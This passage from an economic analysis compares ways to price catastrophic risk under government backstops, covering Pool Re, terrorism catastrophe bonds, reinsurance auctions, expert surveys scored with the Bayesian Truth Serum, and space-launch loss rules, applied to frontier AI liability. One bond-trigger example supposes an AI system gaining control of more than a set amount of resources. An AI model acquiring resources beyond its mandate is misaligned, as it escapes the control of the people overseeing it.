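GAO distinguished two kinds of charge. A premium-like charge would aim to cover the government's expected losses and could replace recoupment. A backstop charge would be a fee for the government's promise, and recoupment would still pay for the losses. Only a premium-like charge based on risk would require an estimate of that risk, and GAO doubted that anyone could produce a good one. Four industry associations, three insurers, a broker and a state regulator told GAO that no reliable model of man-made catastrophes existed. The government could instead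 set the charge as a percentage of existing terrorism premiums, but those don't accurately reflect the risk, so the charge wouldn't either.

Insurers receive the federal reinsurance for free, so they have an interest in arguing that nobody can price it. But a good model of terrorism losses would help them in their own business, and they evidently did not have one.

A backstop charge would be easier to run because nobody would have to estimate losses, but it would therefore provide no information about them. The British and Australian governments both receive a charge of this kind.

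### Britain's Pool Re

After the IRA's bombing campaign in the early 1990s, businesses in Britain's major cities could no longer insure their buildings against terrorism. In 1993 the insurance industry and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer that now has more than 100 member insurers. It has paid £634 million for 13 certified attacks and has never called on the Treasury's guarantee. Pool Re's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–2026* (2026) sets out who would pay for a major attack.

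| Layer at March 2026, lowest first | Size | Who sets its price |
|---|---|---|
| Members' own share | £0.45 billion | Each insurer |
| Pool Re's fund, first part | £0.45 billion | Pool Re, using a model |
| Catastrophe bond | £0.10 billion | Investors |
| Private reinsurance | £2.75 billion | International reinsurers |
| Pool Re's fund, second part | £6.99 billion | Pool Re, using a model |
| Past payments to the Treasury | £2.37 billion | The Treasury, by formula |
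| Treasury loans | Unlimited | The Treasury, by formula |

In return for its guarantee, the Treasury receives half of the premiums that members pay to Pool Re and a quarter of Pool Re's surplus. In 2025–26 these payments were £131.9 million and £101.2 million. The surplus payment depends heavily on financial markets, because Pool Re's investments earned £493.5 million that year, nearly twice what it collected in premiums. A good year for shares and bonds therefore makes the guarantee more expensive even if the risk of terrorism has not changed. The guarantee also has no upper limit, so an outsider cannot divide the charge by the amount of cover to get a ceiling on the chance of a loss.

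The private reinsurance layer is more informative. *Pool Re finalises renewal of £2.75bn retrocession placement* (Gallin, 2026) reports that 65 reinsurers share the layer and that it covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which many American insurers exclude. Pool Re spent £52.2 million on private reinsurance in 2025–26, about 1.9% of the £2.75 billion limit. Unless the reinsurers underpriced the risk, the yearly chance that losses exceed a given point in the layer, averaged across the layer, is at most about 1 in 53.

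However, the price can change for reasons unrelated to terrorism. At the March 2026 renewal, Pool Re negotiated a 14% risk-adjusted price reduction, which it attributed to favourable market conditions. Around the same time, the government raised the threat level to "severe". The reduction therefore probably reflects a smaller loading (the amount charged above the expected payout) rather than a lower expected payout.

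Members' choices also show how likely they think losses are. Until 2025, they declared individual properties to Pool Re and took prices from a manual. Under the new scheme, described in Pool Re's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–2025* (2025), each insurer gets one price for its whole portfolio and chooses how much of the loss to keep. Suppose Pool Re charges an insurer £1 million if it keeps the first £5 million of losses, and £800,000 if it keeps the first £10 million. An insurer that keeps £10 million must expect the extra layer to cost it less than £200,000 a year, which puts the average chance of losses in that layer below 4%. Members' combined share of losses rose from £275 million before the change to £536 million in April 2026, which suggests that many of them thought Pool Re was charging more than the lowest layers would cost them.

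Pool Re is also trying to extend terrorism cover to small and medium-sized businesses, about 95% of which have none. Since April 2026 it has offered insurers a discount if they include the cover as standard at little or no extra cost. Many more businesses should then have cover, but their policies may not list a separate charge for it. An outsider looking for a price would have to rely on what Pool Re charges the insurer for its whole portfolio.

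Pool Re's chief executive, Tom Clementi, says the government guarantee might be tested by, for example, an attack that contaminated a city with chemical or biological weapons. The private reinsurers have priced the first part of such a loss, up to about £3.75 billion if the layers pay in order. Above that, the price comes from Pool Re's model and, for the largest losses, from the Treasury's formula.

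### Auctioning federal reinsurance

The government could also let buyers set the price. *The Role of Government Contracts in Discretionary Reinsurance Markets for Natural Disasters* (Lewis and Murdock, 1996) proposed that the federal government auction catastrophe reinsurance contracts to insurers. Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake had just made private reinsurance scarce and expensive.

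Lewis and Murdock (1999), in *Alternative Means of Redistributing Catastrophic Risk in a National Risk-Management System*, argue that insurers need a way to spread losses over time, because they collect modest premiums each year but may suddenly owe many years' worth at once. They propose that the government sell reinsurance contracts that pay according to the whole industry's losses, with private sellers eventually taking over the market. The government would set a minimum price above its expected cost so that private reinsurers could undercut it.

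Suppose each contract pays $1 million if disasters cost insurers more than $50 billion in a year, and the winning bids are $20,000. The price is 2% of the payout, but the chance of a payout could still be higher than 2%. In ordinary insurance the seller sets the price and pays the claims, whereas in this auction insurers set the price as buyers and taxpayers pay the claims. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a $50 billion disaster even with the contract, or that expects a government rescue, has little reason to bid, so the price could be well below the expected payout. Anxious insurers might instead bid well above it.

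To set the minimum price, the government would need an official estimate of the risk. For hurricanes it could use computer models, which in the 1990s put Florida's expected losses at $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion a year, more than insurers' total homeowners' premiums of $1.2 billion. If the government set the minimum too low, taxpayers would subsidise the buyers. The Cato Institute's *Rethinking Disaster Policy* warned that federal disaster reinsurance would probably increase taxpayers' costs. In an auction of AI cover, only a handful of frontier developers would bid, and they could agree to keep their bids low.

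### Catastrophe bonds

Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money for a possible claim in advance, and a company created for the purpose holds it in safe assets. The sponsor buying the cover pays investors a yearly spread on top of what those assets earn. If the catastrophe defined in the contract occurs, some or all of the money goes to the sponsor. Otherwise investors get it back when the bond matures. Because the money is already set aside, the bond's price reflects the full promised payout, including losses that a seller without such funds might be unable to pay.

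In 2019, Pool Re launched the first catastrophe bond to cover only terrorism. It provided £75 million of cover once members' net losses passed £500 million, according to Insurance Post's *Pool Re launches first terrorism cat bond*. Each of Pool Re's later bonds has been for £100 million. Pool Re (2025) gives the price of the third bond, and Artemis' *Pool Re secures £100m of terrorism retro from fourth Baltic PCC catastrophe* compares the series.

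| Year issued | Expected loss per year | Spread per year | Spread divided by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.38% | 5.5% | 2.3 |
| 2025 | about 2.5% | 5.9% | 2.32 |
| 2026 | 2.52% | 5.5% | 2.18 |

Outsiders can see the loading on these bonds, unlike the loading on an ordinary premium. On the 2026 bond it was slightly more than half of the spread. But the expected loss comes from a specialist's model (Moody's supplied the one for 2025, Artemis reports), and investors may disagree with it. If they demand a high spread, an outsider can't tell whether they think the model understates the risk or want more pay for bearing it. The spread fell by 0.4 percentage points between 2025 and 2026 while the modelled risk hardly changed.

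An expected loss of 2.5% means roughly a 1 in 40 chance each year of losing the money. The bonds sit below Pool Re's private reinsurance, so their price reflects the risk of moderately large attacks, not the worst ones.

Reti and Weil propose similar bonds for frontier AI. They estimate that the bonds would cost 10% to 14% of the cover each year, made up of the 2% expected loss plus four to six times that amount to compensate investors for uncertainty. At the ratio of price to expected loss that Pool Re paid in 2026, they would cost 4.4%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would buy roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover at Reti and Weil's estimated rates. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would still cover at most 1% of the losses from a $500 billion accident.

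Each developer's payment would include a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices. Safer developers would pay less, but the people compiling the index would set that part of the price and might have no money at stake.

The likely buyers of AI catastrophe bonds are hedge funds and funds that specialise in insurance risk. An AI disaster would probably also drive down technology shares, so these investors might lose money on the bond and the rest of their portfolio at the same time. They could offset this by betting against technology shares, but would presumably want the developer to pay for that. Trout and colleagues doubt that the bonds would reveal much, because investors know far less than developers and someone would still have to make a costly assessment of the risk. They also note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

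The contract must also define the event that triggers payment, and Reti and Weil consider three options:

- **Court-awarded damages.** These match the harm for which a developer is liable, but victims and investors could wait years for a decision.
- **A measurable event.** An example would be an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources. Payment would be fast, but a catastrophe might happen without meeting the definition, or the other way round.
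- **Total AI losses across the industry.** Nobody would have to decide which developer was responsible, but careful developers would pay for careless ones.

They suggest a combination in which a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court later confirms liability.

The payout trigger determines what the price measures. If the trigger is court-awarded damages, the price includes a forecast of what judges will do, whereas if it is a measurable event, the price reflects the chance of that event, whether or not anyone is harmed.

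### Small bonds for very large losses

A bond can be much smaller than the disaster that triggers it. Suppose a $100 million bond pays out in full if AI accidents cause more than $100 billion of damage in a year. Its expected loss, as a percentage of its face value, is the chance of that much damage. This would be zero if developer A were the only developer in the market and 0.1% if developer B were. The bond is a larger version of the one-dollar slice in the layer formula, placed far above any private policy limit.

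The spreads on bonds with thresholds of $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion would indicate how quickly the chance of a loss falls as its size grows, which premiums for capped policies cannot show. The bonds would compensate very few victims, so the country would still need a backstop, but it would no longer obscure the risk of the largest losses. The government could sponsor the bonds itself. At a spread of 3%, a $100 million bond would cost it $3 million a year.

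Loading would be a serious problem at such low probabilities. Under the two-thirds pricing rule, investors who thought the chance was 0.1% would want 1% a year, and those who thought it was 0.2% would want about 1.6%. Outsiders would notice the increase, but they couldn't tell from the price alone whether investors thought the chance had risen or had just become more nervous. Someone would also have to decide which damage AI had caused, and with a $100 billion threshold, a dispute over that could last for years.

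### Paying experts for honest estimates

Trout's 2024 indemnity scheme would use a survey instead of underwriters to price risk. Every developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay the government a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely those disasters are.

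Nobody can mark an expert's answer about a disaster that has never happened, so the survey needs to reward honesty without knowing the truth. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than respondents predicted:

points = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)

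The average here is a geometric mean, and a second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose a survey asks 100 experts whether a planned training run has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. They all know that the evidence has convinced either 40 or 10 of them that it does, and they initially consider the two cases equally likely. Convinced experts take their own view as a sign that many others share it, so they put the chance of the 40-expert case at 80% and predict that 34% will answer yes. Unconvinced experts put it at 40% and predict 22%. If 40 are in fact convinced and everyone answers honestly, the scores are as follows.

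| Answer | Share who gave it | Average predicted share | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 26% | +0.42 |
| No | 60% | 73% | −0.20 |

"Yes" wins even though most experts answered no, because it was more common than they had predicted. If only 10 experts were convinced, "yes" would lose 0.83 points and "no" would gain 0.16. The experts don't know which case is true when they answer, so they have to weigh both. A convinced expert expects to gain 0.17 points by answering yes and lose 0.12 by answering no. An unconvinced expert expects to gain 0.02 by answering no and lose 0.33 by answering yes. Both do better by being honest, as long as they expect most others to be honest too.

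Developers have a reason to lie, though, because low estimates mean low fees. If a false answer saved a developer $10 million but lowered its score by 0.3 points, the reward would have to exceed $33 million per point to make honesty more profitable. Trout suggests either greatly increasing the reward or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. The second option is cheaper, but a developer's answers would then affect only its competitors' fees, so it might exaggerate the risk to raise them.

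Trout sees that temptation as a partial defence against collusion, since any developer could gain by breaking an agreement to report low figures. But the same few companies would answer the survey every year, which would make such an agreement easier to sustain. Trout would therefore fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and have independent experts make up the vast majority of respondents. Participants also could not poll experts just before the survey, because each participant's predictions have to come from their own private knowledge.

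The fee might also barely reflect how risky each developer is. Trout criticises the nuclear indemnity fee for depending only on a reactor's size, yet recommends basing the AI fee on computing power. Careful and careless developers would therefore pay the same fee for equally large training runs unless the survey also covered their safety measures.

The larger weakness is that the scoring rule compares respondents only with one another, not with events. If they all underestimated the risk, none of them would lose money and taxpayers would cover the shortfall. But the method doesn't depend on anyone surviving to pay or collect a claim, so it could put a price on the risk of human extinction, which no insurer or bond investor has a financial reason to do.

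### Official estimates in space-launch law

Since 1988, American law has divided losses from commercial space launches between companies and the government. The Federal Aviation Administration estimates each launch's maximum probable loss, which for harm to the public is the largest loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. The launch company must have insurance or other funds to cover that amount, up to $500 million. The government covers claims above the required coverage, up to a ceiling that was about $2.7 billion in 2013, but only if Congress appropriates the money. Above the ceiling, the company is liable again.

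Unlike a capped policy's premium, the maximum probable loss is evidence of how large a loss could be, because it estimates the size of a loss at a fixed probability. If a regulator set the threshold for AI at 1 in 10,000, the maximum probable loss would be $1 billion for developer A and $500 billion for developer B. At 1 in 500, it would be $1 billion for both, because B's worst accident is less likely than that. The threshold has to be low enough to include the disasters that matter, since the figure does not reflect anything rarer.

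Officials calculate this number instead of a market setting it, and they lose no money if they are wrong. A launch company benefits from a low figure because it can buy less insurance. For rockets, engineers can at least model where debris would fall and how many people live there. An AI regulator would have no comparable model and would probably have to rely on developers for much of its information.

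### What a larger private share costs

When private parties keep more of the tail, they have more reason to estimate it carefully, but they must also have more money available. The table shows this for developer B, assuming that investors put up the whole private share of B's worst accident in advance and want 3% a year above their expected loss, about what Pool Re's 2026 bond pays.

| Private share of every loss | Money needed for a $500 billion accident | Expected payout per year | Loading per year |
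|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 billion | $10 million | $300 million |
| 10% | $50 billion | $51 million | $1.5 billion |
| 20% | $100 billion | $102 million | $3 billion |
| 100% | $500 billion | $509 million | $15 billion |

Investors would probably want more than 3% for AI risk, although an insurer that used the same capital to back unrelated policies could charge less. Most of the price in every row is loading, but the loading is informative here because it depends on the size of the worst accident. With a 2% share, B would pay about $310 million a year and A about $800,000. That gap greatly overstates the 51-fold difference in their expected harm, but it clearly shows that B is more dangerous.

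There would not be enough private insurance to cover the largest shares. A 20% share of B's worst accident would be $100 billion, and Trout and colleagues consider events above $50 billion all but uninsurable. If the law required such a share, B might find no insurer willing to cover it at any price, and outsiders would learn only that insurers had refused. A 2% share would give insurers less reason to study B closely, but they might be able to cover it.
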